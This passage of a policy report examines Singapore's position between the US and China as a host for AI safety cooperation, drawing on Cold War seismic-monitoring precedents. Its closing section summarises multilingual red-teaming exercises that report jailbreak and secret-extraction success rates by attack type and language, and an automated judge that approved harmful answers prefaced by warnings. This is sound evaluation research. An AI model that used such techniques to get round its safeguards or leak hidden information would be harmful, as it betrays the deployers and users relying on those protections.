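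Washington can also cut off access to models. After a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, a member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked how Singapore would secure access to frontier models. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied in July that these models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but make up a small part of demand, and that Singapore would use several providers. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital or a bank, but less reassuring for a safety institute, which needs access to a particular model to test it.

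China's open-weight models are the obvious alternative to American ones. AI Singapore built earlier versions of its SEA-LION model on Meta's and Google's models, and in 2025 it built one on Alibaba's Qwen. However, in August 2026 TechCentral carried a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Using several providers helps only if the two governments do not restrict access at the same time.

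### The chip-diversion cases

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some buyers have tried to get around the limits through third countries. Nvidia's accounts drew suspicion to Singapore. In its 2025 financial year, the company billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales by value there. Multinational companies are often billed in Singapore for goods they use elsewhere, which explains much of the gap but also makes diversion harder to spot.

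In January 2025 John Moolenaar of the US House committee on China and his Democratic colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing unless they cracked down on shipments to China. The next month, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, then the law and home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, which were then sent to Malaysia but may have had a different final destination. The case involved about US$390 million in transactions. In October 2025 the police confirmed that they were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, which said it had complied with US rules.

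The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, which is fraud under Singapore's own law. The government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but will not let companies use deception to evade them. It can therefore act on some American concerns without joining American sanctions against China. But a Chinese official may care only that fewer chips arrive, and an American official may object that a smuggler who deceives nobody in Singapore could go unpunished.

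### What Singapore signed in Pax Silica

Singapore's official cooperation with Washington on AI predates the Trump administration's coalition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced a joint working group on AI governance, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2023) acknowledged "alignment in our approaches". In January 2025, however, a Biden administration rule left Singapore out of the group of close allies that could buy AI chips most freely. President Trump withdrew the rule in May.

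Singapore joined that coalition, Pax Silica, at its launch in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to MDDI, Chng Kai Fong, a senior civil servant, represented Singapore, and the declaration's other signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, Ang (2025) described the group as Washington's most trusted AI partners. By August 2026 the coalition had grown to 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

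The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers topics from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models, but contains no deadlines, quotas or penalties. Its most sensitive passage supports cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" to protect technology from undue access or control. The word "respective" lets each state keep its own rules, which is consistent with Singapore's use of fraud law in the server case. The signatories also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices.

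The declaration does not name China. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version that called for networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", but the copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits those words. The harsher version looks like an earlier draft. If so, the negotiators removed a phrase that Singapore would have struggled to defend in Beijing.

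At first, membership required very little. When another member of parliament, Louis Chua, asked in January what Singapore was contributing and which of its companies were involved, MDDI (2026) mentioned opportunities in manufacturing and AI infrastructure but named no contribution or company. The Carnegie Endowment found in March that the coalition had not yet attached any licensing requirements to its promise of access to technology. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* said the coalition's early approach differed from telling partners not to do business with Beijing, but warned that this could change.

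By August, the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries, including Pax Silica members, that had signed a separate American statement on AI. According to TechCentral, the draft described the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It didn't name China's organisation, but an American official explained the message as "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not determine when, or in what form, the department would send the letter. If the draft becomes policy, Singapore's non-binding signature will come with a condition that is not in the declaration.

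### Investment and the Manus case

Singapore and China depend on each other through investment as well as trade in goods. Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, while American companies are the largest foreign investors in Singapore. Singapore would risk its money in China by quarrelling with Beijing, and American investment and jobs at home by quarrelling with Washington.

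Chinese technology companies also move to Singapore to reach foreign customers and capital. Critics call the move "Singapore-washing" when a company changes its address but keeps its staff, technology or control in China. The best-known case is Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company.

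China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's planning agency prohibited it in a one-line order, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Chinese threat to Singapore*. By then Meta had moved more than 100 Manus employees into its Singapore office. IndraStra's *The End of ‘Singapore-Washing’?* (2026) cites reports that Chinese authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the review.

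Beijing thus claimed authority over a Singapore-based company because of its Chinese origins. American export rules can similarly apply to a chip resold from Singapore. The travel ban is the more worrying precedent for a host of scientific meetings, because a Chinese researcher with valuable knowledge needs Beijing's permission to leave, even for a neutral country.

### What the November visit produced

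Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's four-day trip to China in November 2026 brought closer cooperation on AI, mostly on its uses. Yew reported that Wong and Premier Li Qiang discussed applications in health care and manufacturing. They also talked about the need for international coordination on AI safety. The two countries began negotiating an upgrade to their free trade agreement, which may add rules for the digital economy. Wong also hoped to extend cooperation to cross-border data flows.

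The reported results include no joint safety project apart from IMDA's mapping of the two countries' governance frameworks. Health and factory applications are less likely to alarm Washington than joint work on frontier models or advanced chips would be.

### The invitation to join WAICO

China's rival project grew out of its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Li presented in Shanghai in July 2025 along with a proposal for a new international organisation. The plan favours open-source AI, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. It also calls for testing for risks and sharing information about threats. Xi promoted the proposed organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

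On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that the number of founding members had risen to 38 by early November. China then ratified the agreement, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said that it would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

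| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | China |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Organisation founded by an international agreement |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI | AI cooperation, governance and access |
| Size | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Southeast Asian members | Singapore, Philippines | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
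| Singapore's position | Signed in December 2025 | Invited |

yam News' *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) is the source for the Southeast Asian members, and it reported in September that Kazakhstan was the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica. WAICO is an organisation with a legal agreement behind it, so if Singapore joined to balance its signature on Pax Silica, it would commit itself more formally to the Chinese project than to the American one.

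Josephine Teo told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its wider relations with China and other AI initiatives. According to MDDI (2026), the decision depends on an initiative's objectives, the areas of common interest, its fit with Singapore's existing work, and the country's overall interests. Teo called it "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between initiatives, and noted that Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. No later decision is publicly known, and the reports of Wong's November visit mention none.

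Yam News quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, who thinks joining the organisation in Shanghai could give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organisation is substantial and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thinks membership could also give Singapore access to technology it can't develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States. But analysts warn that joining could lead to American technology sanctions. Singapore relies on American chips, so even a small chance of losing them could outweigh the benefits of membership.

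### Accusations of leaning

Singapore's leaders say they act on principle and remain open to technology from both the US and China, but critics in both countries have disagreed. In 2016 China's Global Times accused Singapore of trying to insert support for the Philippines' South China Sea case into a summit document, which Singapore's ambassador denied. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, often echoed Beijing's positions, and Singapore's ambassador in Washington objected to the report.

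Singapore is clearly closer to the United States on defence and advanced technology. Its trade is more evenly divided, and it buys AI for everyday uses from both countries. Its diplomatic record is harder to classify, because a government that supports a rule will annoy whichever power breaks it. Both sides complain about Singapore, but their complaints concern different things and so do not prove that it stands in the middle.

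The two powers have also become more open about wanting countries to choose between them. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University said in August that both had long put pressure on Southeast Asia but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly" (NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026)). But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who helped plan Singapore's first scientific exchange, told Eco-Business that "we don't have to put everything under a geopolitical lens" (*China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*).

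### Acceptance matters more than distance

A host can be closer to one power than the other, as long as each believes that its people can attend safely and that the host will treat them fairly. American bases in Singapore do not prevent a Tsinghua professor from commenting on a research agenda that will be public. They would matter far more at a secret meeting on military AI, where Chinese participants might worry about surveillance.

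The second exchange supports this view. It drew more contributors from Chinese institutions than the first, even though it took place five months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration. But it came before WAICO was founded and the American draft letter leaked, when joining one group did not yet look like rejecting the other.

Singapore could now lose some of that acceptance if it refused outright to join WAICO while remaining in Pax Silica, especially if ministers gave American pressure as the reason. Joining could cause the opposite problem if Washington carried out its threat. Delaying avoids both problems for now, and observer status might too, if WAICO offers it. Neither would help much if Pax Silica required its members to exclude Chinese institutions from shared research facilities, because Singapore would then have to choose between meeting its obligations and hosting Chinese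 researchers.

A sanctions dispute could disrupt the meetings even if both governments still approved of them. If Washington put a Singaporean university on a restricted list because one of its laboratories had passed chips to China, American companies' lawyers would probably tell their scientists to stay away from any event the university helped organise. If that university were Nanyang Technological University, which houses the AI safety institute, Singapore would have to find another organiser.

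## What neutral hosts achieved in the Cold War

American and Soviet experts also met in small countries during the Cold War, and historians have since read many of the records. Five cases, some with hosts that were not neutral, help show what a host can contribute besides a venue and whether the same results would have come without the host.

| Case | Place | Host country's position | Who organised the work |
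|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Geneva | Neutral | The nuclear powers |
| Pugwash conferences, from 1957 | Pugwash, Canada, then many countries | NATO member | Scientists |
| Arms talks, from 1969 | Helsinki and Vienna | Neutral | The two blocs' delegations |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, from 1972 | Laxenburg, Austria | Neutral | National academies and similar bodies |
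| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Geneva, under Swedish chairmen | Neutral | A disarmament conference |

### Geneva, 1958

By 1958 radioactive fallout had turned much public opinion against nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air fairly easily, but an underground one could be mistaken for an earthquake. President Eisenhower proposed that experts study whether anyone could police a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a ban was a political question, but then agreed. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July, without a Swiss delegation. It used UN buildings but was not a UN meeting, as Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

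The experts disagreed most about how many monitoring posts a ban would need. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. Sir William Penney, who led the British experts, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan.

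Evidence sometimes changed minds. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA describes a dispute over how far sound waves from an explosion would carry. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests, and the Soviet delegation accepted the scientists' much shorter ranges with minor changes. Weeks later the delegation also accepted that a country's own aircraft, with foreign observers on board, might have to collect samples over its territory.

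The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on the basis of its report, in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project. But the experts' figures for underground explosions relied on one American test. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows American officials discussing better data from new tests that October. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the planned network would reach its 90 per cent target only for events of about 20 kilotons, not five. The Soviet side refused to consider the new data, and nobody built the network.

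The American correction was also badly wrong. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

Swiss neutrality made little difference to any of this. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had agreed to the talks by letter, the compromise came from an American ally, and the new data would have undermined an agreement no matter where it was reached.

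### Pugwash and the Austrian institute

A year earlier, 22 scientists from ten countries had met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Canada belonged to NATO, but three of the scientists came from the Soviet Union and one from China. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born nearby, paid for the meeting and lent his house, and the Canadian government did not organise it. The conferences have since continued in many countries, and participants speak for themselves, as they do in Singapore.

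Governments sometimes took up ideas from these meetings. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea within months, offering that December to accept three black boxes on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted more inspections, the two sides did not agree, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

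Austria restored a former imperial palace near Vienna for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and charged it a nominal rent. Bodies from 12 countries founded the institute in 1972, and the American and Soviet members were the main contributors. Its researchers avoided military questions and worked on problems such as energy, water and pollution.

The institute influenced policy most clearly through its computer model of acid rain, which estimated where each country's sulphur pollution fell and which cuts would protect soils and lakes at the lowest cost. European governments used it in negotiating a 1994 agreement that set different targets for different countries. The model was probably easier to accept because it came from an institute that belonged to neither bloc, though the governments might have managed with another. The institute had already survived losing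 US government funding in the early 1980s, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership.

### Helsinki and Vienna

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. In May 1972 they produced a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Finland and Austria supplied buildings, security and discretion. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, settled some of the hardest questions privately in Washington, so the delegations in Helsinki and Vienna were not always at the centre of the talks.

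Vienna also hosted talks on cutting conventional forces in central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1989 and ended without an agreement. Soviet policy had changed by the time new talks on the same general subject began there in March 1989, and these produced a treaty in 20 months.

Finland offered in 1969 to host the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, held the preparatory talks, and worked with other neutral and non-aligned delegations on compromise texts. The resulting Helsinki Final Act of 1975 included a promise to give notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, so it might well have taken place elsewhere. The neutral delegations had more effect on the wording than on whether the governments met.

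### Sweden and the seismic experts

Sweden first tried to help in 1962, when it joined seven other non-aligned countries in proposing an international commission of scientists to examine suspected nuclear tests. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a 1966 history by Harold Jacobson and Eric Stein, explains that the proposal left it unclear whether a country would have to admit inspectors. Washington argued that it would, and Moscow disagreed. The eight countries refused to say who was right because they did not want to appear to take sides, and because some of their delegates feared getting out of their technical depth. Jacobson and Stein judged that the proposal had apparently brought agreement no closer.

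In the same talks, Sweden suggested an inventory of the world's detection stations and a plan for linking them. It returned to this work in the 1970s with more expertise. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part, credits two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After an expert meeting in 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would lead nowhere and that a group needed a mandate from governments and a steady programme. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted Sweden's proposal and created the Group of Scientific Experts.

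Swedes chaired the group for all 20 years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, and Stockholm housed one of its data centres. Sweden was not its host in the ordinary sense, because the group met in Geneva. Frode Ringdal of Norway, a NATO member, was scientific secretary throughout. American and Soviet experts took part from the early sessions, and Chinese experts had joined by 1986.

The experts were trying to locate distant events from ground waves that travel at different speeds. If a fast wave covers 8 kilometres a second and a slow one 3.5, a station 560 kilometres from an explosion records them after 70 and 160 seconds. The 90-second gap gives the station's distance from the explosion, even if nobody there knows when it happened, and distances from three well-placed stations give its position. Telling an explosion from an earthquake takes further analysis.

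The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and strength. Stations typically recorded ten or more events a day and sent these measurements by telex over the weather services' network. Level II was mainly the full recordings, which countries would send on request when an event looked interesting. This kept the traffic small enough for 1970s equipment.

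By 1978 the group had proposed a design with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) notes that the monitoring system for today's test-ban treaty is based on that design.

### Three trials

The first large trial ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent Level I data, which centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington used to identify and locate seismic events. Almost all the events were earthquakes, which were suitable for practice.

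The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) called the trial very successful, but in March 1986, 15 months after it ended, the experts were still redrafting their detailed account of it. Delegations also disagreed about the work's purpose. Some considered it "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty banning all tests, while others thought such matters were outside a technical group's responsibilities. The group continued its work without settling the question.

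The 1991 trial was harder because it included full recordings. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days, and a fourth centre, in Canberra, joined the other three. According to the report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), about a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals arrived late, and analysts could not match more than half to any event. All four centres had found only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. Half of the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and few were in Africa or South America.

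These failures improved the design. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the 1991 trial confirmed that a monitoring system should have a single data centre. The group tested this arrangement from January 1995 with a centre near Washington, which employed about 50 people and cost the United States an estimated $30 million a year. Sixty countries eventually took part, and the centre's software went to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

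The trials therefore depended on a superpower's money as well as Swedish leadership. Even the smaller contributions were expensive. Norway's institute had too little national funding to run a data centre in 1984 or 1991, although the United States had paid for its main seismic stations.

### Twenty years to a treaty

Governments began formal negotiations on a comprehensive test ban in 1994. Their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, required them to take the seismic group's work into account. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. According to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, as well as stations that detect sound waves or sample the air for radioactive particles.

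The treaty has still not taken effect, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The monitoring network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty's timing depended on political obstacles that seismologists could not remove. The Acronym Institute reports that the treaty could not be concluded earlier because China wanted to continue testing and France wanted to keep the option open until it had elected a new president in 1995.

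Without the group, the nuclear powers would still have had good seismology. By 1970, the US government had spent about $450 million on a research programme for detecting explosions. But negotiators would have had little more than two years to design a shared system and persuade dozens of countries that it worked. The group probably saved them a great deal of time and made the treaty easier to defend at home. Most accounts of its success come from its own members, who have reason to be proud, but the Vienna network is strong evidence for those accounts.

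Dahlman attributes the result partly to the group's long mandate and continuous leadership. He also valued its link to a political body, which made governments more willing to pay for stations and trials. Governments could accept the work because it did not commit them to start negotiations. The 1958 experts had seven weeks and data from one underground test, and their governments tried to base a treaty on their findings almost immediately.

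### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 American and Soviet scientists cooperated without a neutral host. In Moscow that May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, access the US government did not then have. Private donors paid much of the cost.

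The Soviet Union was then observing a testing moratorium that Mikhail Gorbachev had begun in August 1985. When it resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project still showed that Moscow would let foreigners monitor from its territory, which it had resisted for decades. In August 1986, a few weeks after the first recordings, the Soviet Union proposed that the Swedish-led group exchange full seismic recordings. One may have contributed to the other, but Gorbachev's new policy could explain both.

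Two years later the governments ran an official experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's site. The explosions were of similar size, but a Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the one in Nevada and 6.9 for the one in Kazakhstan. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 1.8 means waves about 63 times as large. The ground under the two sites carries waves differently, which helps explain why the United States had suspected Moscow of exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Ringdal and colleagues report that another method, also developed in Norway, gave a result consistent with the limit and that the controversy died away. Norway was an American ally using instruments that the United States had paid for, so neutrality cannot explain why the measurement was convincing.

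The NRDC's project counts against the idea that rivals need neutral ground. It needed a Soviet leader who wanted it and scientists who could carry it out. But it involved only two countries and a handful of stations, and it would not have given the other countries in the seismic group a system they could all use.

### Did the scientists change policy?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses Soviet archives and interviews to make the fullest case that contacts between scientists affected decisions on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. Soviet scientists such as Yevgeny Velikhov, who arranged the 1986 project, brought foreign ideas and offers to Gorbachev and helped him defend the halt in testing against critics at home. Evangelista argues that this was possible because power in the Soviet system was so concentrated. Outsiders struggled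 to reach the leader, but an adviser who reached him could change policy quickly.

Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, that a group of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, won over officials in Washington, and passed the ideas to Soviet counterparts at Pugwash and elsewhere. One idea was that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would build more missiles. American participants presented it at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, and the two governments limited such defences eight years later.

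Sceptics offer simpler explanations. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument against missile defence when American leaders put it to him. Moscow became more interested in a limit as the United States moved towards building its own defence, which is consistent with bargaining. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), explain Gorbachev's retreat from the arms race mainly by Soviet economic decline. If they are right, he would have tried to cut military costs whoever his advisers had met. Moscow also chose which scientists could travel, so some may have been passing on official positions rather than changing them.

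Economic decline is a better explanation for why Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race than for why he let American environmentalists set up seismometers in Kazakhstan. The evidence is therefore quite strong that scientists influenced the methods of arms control, but much weaker that they made governments want it, because leaders who already wanted an agreement had good reason to invite scientists in.

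### How far the comparison with AI holds

The seismic group is the best precedent for Singapore because Sweden supplied expertise and continuity as well as diplomacy. Singapore can pay for researchers, run trials and keep the same people in charge for years, and its exchanges, like the group's, don't commit any government to negotiate. The 1991 trial suggests that such work is useful even when much of it goes wrong, provided the organisers publish the failures and try again.

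The two levels of data could suit Prime Minister Wong's proposed pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants could routinely send a few facts about each failure and release full records only when another country asked about a serious case. That would threaten companies less than a duty to hand over full records every time.

Unlike nuclear weapons and test sites, which governments owned, most frontier models belong to private companies, so a Swedish-style data centre for AI would need Anthropic and Alibaba to supply data voluntarily. The NRDC's project suggests that private bodies can sometimes begin before governments are ready. But the project needed Moscow's permission, and an AI company would also need a reason to expose its own product.

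Speed is a bigger problem. The seismic group took eight years to hold its first large trial, and its design took 20 years to be included in a treaty. Seismic waves behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so the early work remained useful. Frontier models change within months, so a group that works slowly enough to satisfy every government could end up testing models nobody uses any more.

The Cold War comparison is weakest on measurement. A station in Norway could record an explosion in Kazakhstan without anyone's permission, and Soviet and American scientists could analyse the same signal. Training a dangerous AI model sends no comparable signal across borders. Testers need access to the model, and even then it may behave differently under test. Scientists also have no unit for dangerous ability comparable to the kiloton for explosions. Even with the kiloton, American experts in 1959 greatly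 overestimated how many earthquakes would look like explosions, and that error helped wreck an agreement. AI testing today looks more like seismology in 1958 than in 1996, which is a reason to run joint trials before governments tie a treaty to a particular threshold.

Singapore's lack of legal neutrality probably matters less. Soviet scientists went to Canada and worked under a Norwegian secretary, though both countries were in NATO. A Swedish government commission found in 1994 that Sweden, officially neutral, had secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war. Both superpowers still accepted Swedish chairmen, who were good at the work and stayed for years.

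Formal neutrality can help in a crisis, however. Because Austria had pledged neutrality in its constitution, Soviet members of IIASA could be fairly sure that it would not change sides. Singapore hedges between the US and China, so its guests have no such assurance.

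## What the multilingual and joint tests found

Since November 2024, Singapore has run or joined six exercises in which people from several countries tested the same AI systems. These are the closest Singapore has come to the seismologists' trials. Most checked whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in languages such as Khmer, Telugu or Japanese.

### Cultural bias in nine countries

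The first test was a red teaming challenge on cultural bias, which IMDA organised with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that evaluates algorithms. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Singapore's SEA-LION, and Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere. Each country's team tested three of the four models, which were given code names, in English and a regional language.

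The testers had to act as ordinary users, not attackers, and look for answers that stereotyped people. Each country first chose the kinds of bias that worried it most. India added caste, for example, and South Korea added physical appearance.

The testers submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, a single question was enough to produce a biased answer. Questions that invited praise for a group or place were especially effective, perhaps because developers had mainly trained their models to avoid insults. An online round that December, with 308 people from seven countries, had almost the same acceptance rate, about 60 per cent.

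About 69 per cent of the accepted cases from the Singapore event were in regional languages and 31 per cent were in English. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but it doesn't show how much weaker, because IMDA counted successes and not attempts. Testers may have asked more questions, or cleverer ones, in the language they speak at home. IMDA acknowledged that the testers' fluency had some influence on the split.

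### Ten languages and an automated judge

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began joint testing in the same month. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a proof of concept in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the testing of a single model.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The teams tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Another AI model, the "judge",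 marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Human speakers of the language then marked the answers, and their verdict decided the published score.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of English. Results were weakest on jailbreaking. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Privacy results, however, were worse in English than in the other languages.

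These scores come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. One person marked all the Farsi answers.

### One set of answers, two scores

The Japanese results show how much a score can depend on who marks the answers. Japan's institute compared the judge's marks with human annotators' marks for one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts.

| | Automated judge | Human annotators |
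|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 41 | 81 |
| Answers accepted | 359 | 319 |
| Score | 89.75% | 79.75% |

The human annotators rejected all 41 answers that the judge rejected and 40 more, so the judge missed about half of the unacceptable answers. A company that required a score of 85 per cent would approve the model if it used the judge's marks but reject it if it used the annotators' marks.

The judge also understated the gap between the two models. It rejected 11 of the other model's 400 answers, while the annotators rejected 30, which lowers that model's score from 97.25 to 92.5 per cent. The gap was 7.5 percentage points by the judge's scores and 12.75 by the annotators'.

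The judge did not reject any answer that the human annotators accepted, so its rejections were reliable in this case, but its approvals were not. The annotators could see the judge's marks, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The network kept the marks on a separate sheet in its next exercise.

Across all the languages, the judge most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Vij and colleagues describe an answer that mentioned possible legal problems while explaining how to have another person's hair DNA-tested. The judge accepted it because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the answer encouraged the user.

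### The data-leakage challenge of 2026

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested whether chatbots and similar applications would reveal hidden information. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). They had three hours to extract this information from seven simulated applications in English and from the same seven in a regional language. The applications ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma.

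Every tester solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all 14. IMDA sorted their attempts into four types and calculated how often each succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in the choice of words or language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changing the form of the text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority or manners | 37.6% | 26.3% |
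| Presenting the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The simple average of the four rates is about 38 per cent in English and 46 per cent in the regional languages. Almost all of this gap comes from attacks that changed the form of the text. Without them, both averages are 44 per cent. The applications therefore had a serious weakness in processing regional-language text, but these figures are not evidence that they were worse at everything outside English.

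IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a tester who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret from an application in English, but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer. This was one person's experience with one application.

The rates also don't measure how often real chatbots leak. The organisers had built weaknesses into the applications, and the two underlying models were closely related and much smaller than frontier models. The testers also attacked the same seven applications in both languages, so what they learned in one language could have helped them in the other.

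### Why safety can weaken outside English

Developers usually have far more training text in English than in a language like Khmer. A model trained on little Khmer text may not connect two phrases that refer to the same secret, so a rule that protects one may not protect the other. Lin Wanxuan of IMDA said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that chatbots often lack enough regional data to pick up local context. Her example was a Thai bank's internal chatbot, meant to explain staff benefits. When testers questioned it in Thai, it named particular shares in a way users could take as investment advice.

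The French results fit this explanation. French accounts for about 4 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on, and the models' average scores in French were within about 1 percentage point of English. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese is also well represented online and one model was more than twice as vulnerable to jailbreaking in Japanese as in English.

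Translation can also spoil a test. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a prompt about copying one no longer tested whether the model would help break the law. The Farsi prompts were written in formal language, though people often chat in an informal version that is quite different. A poor translation can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a harmless reply.

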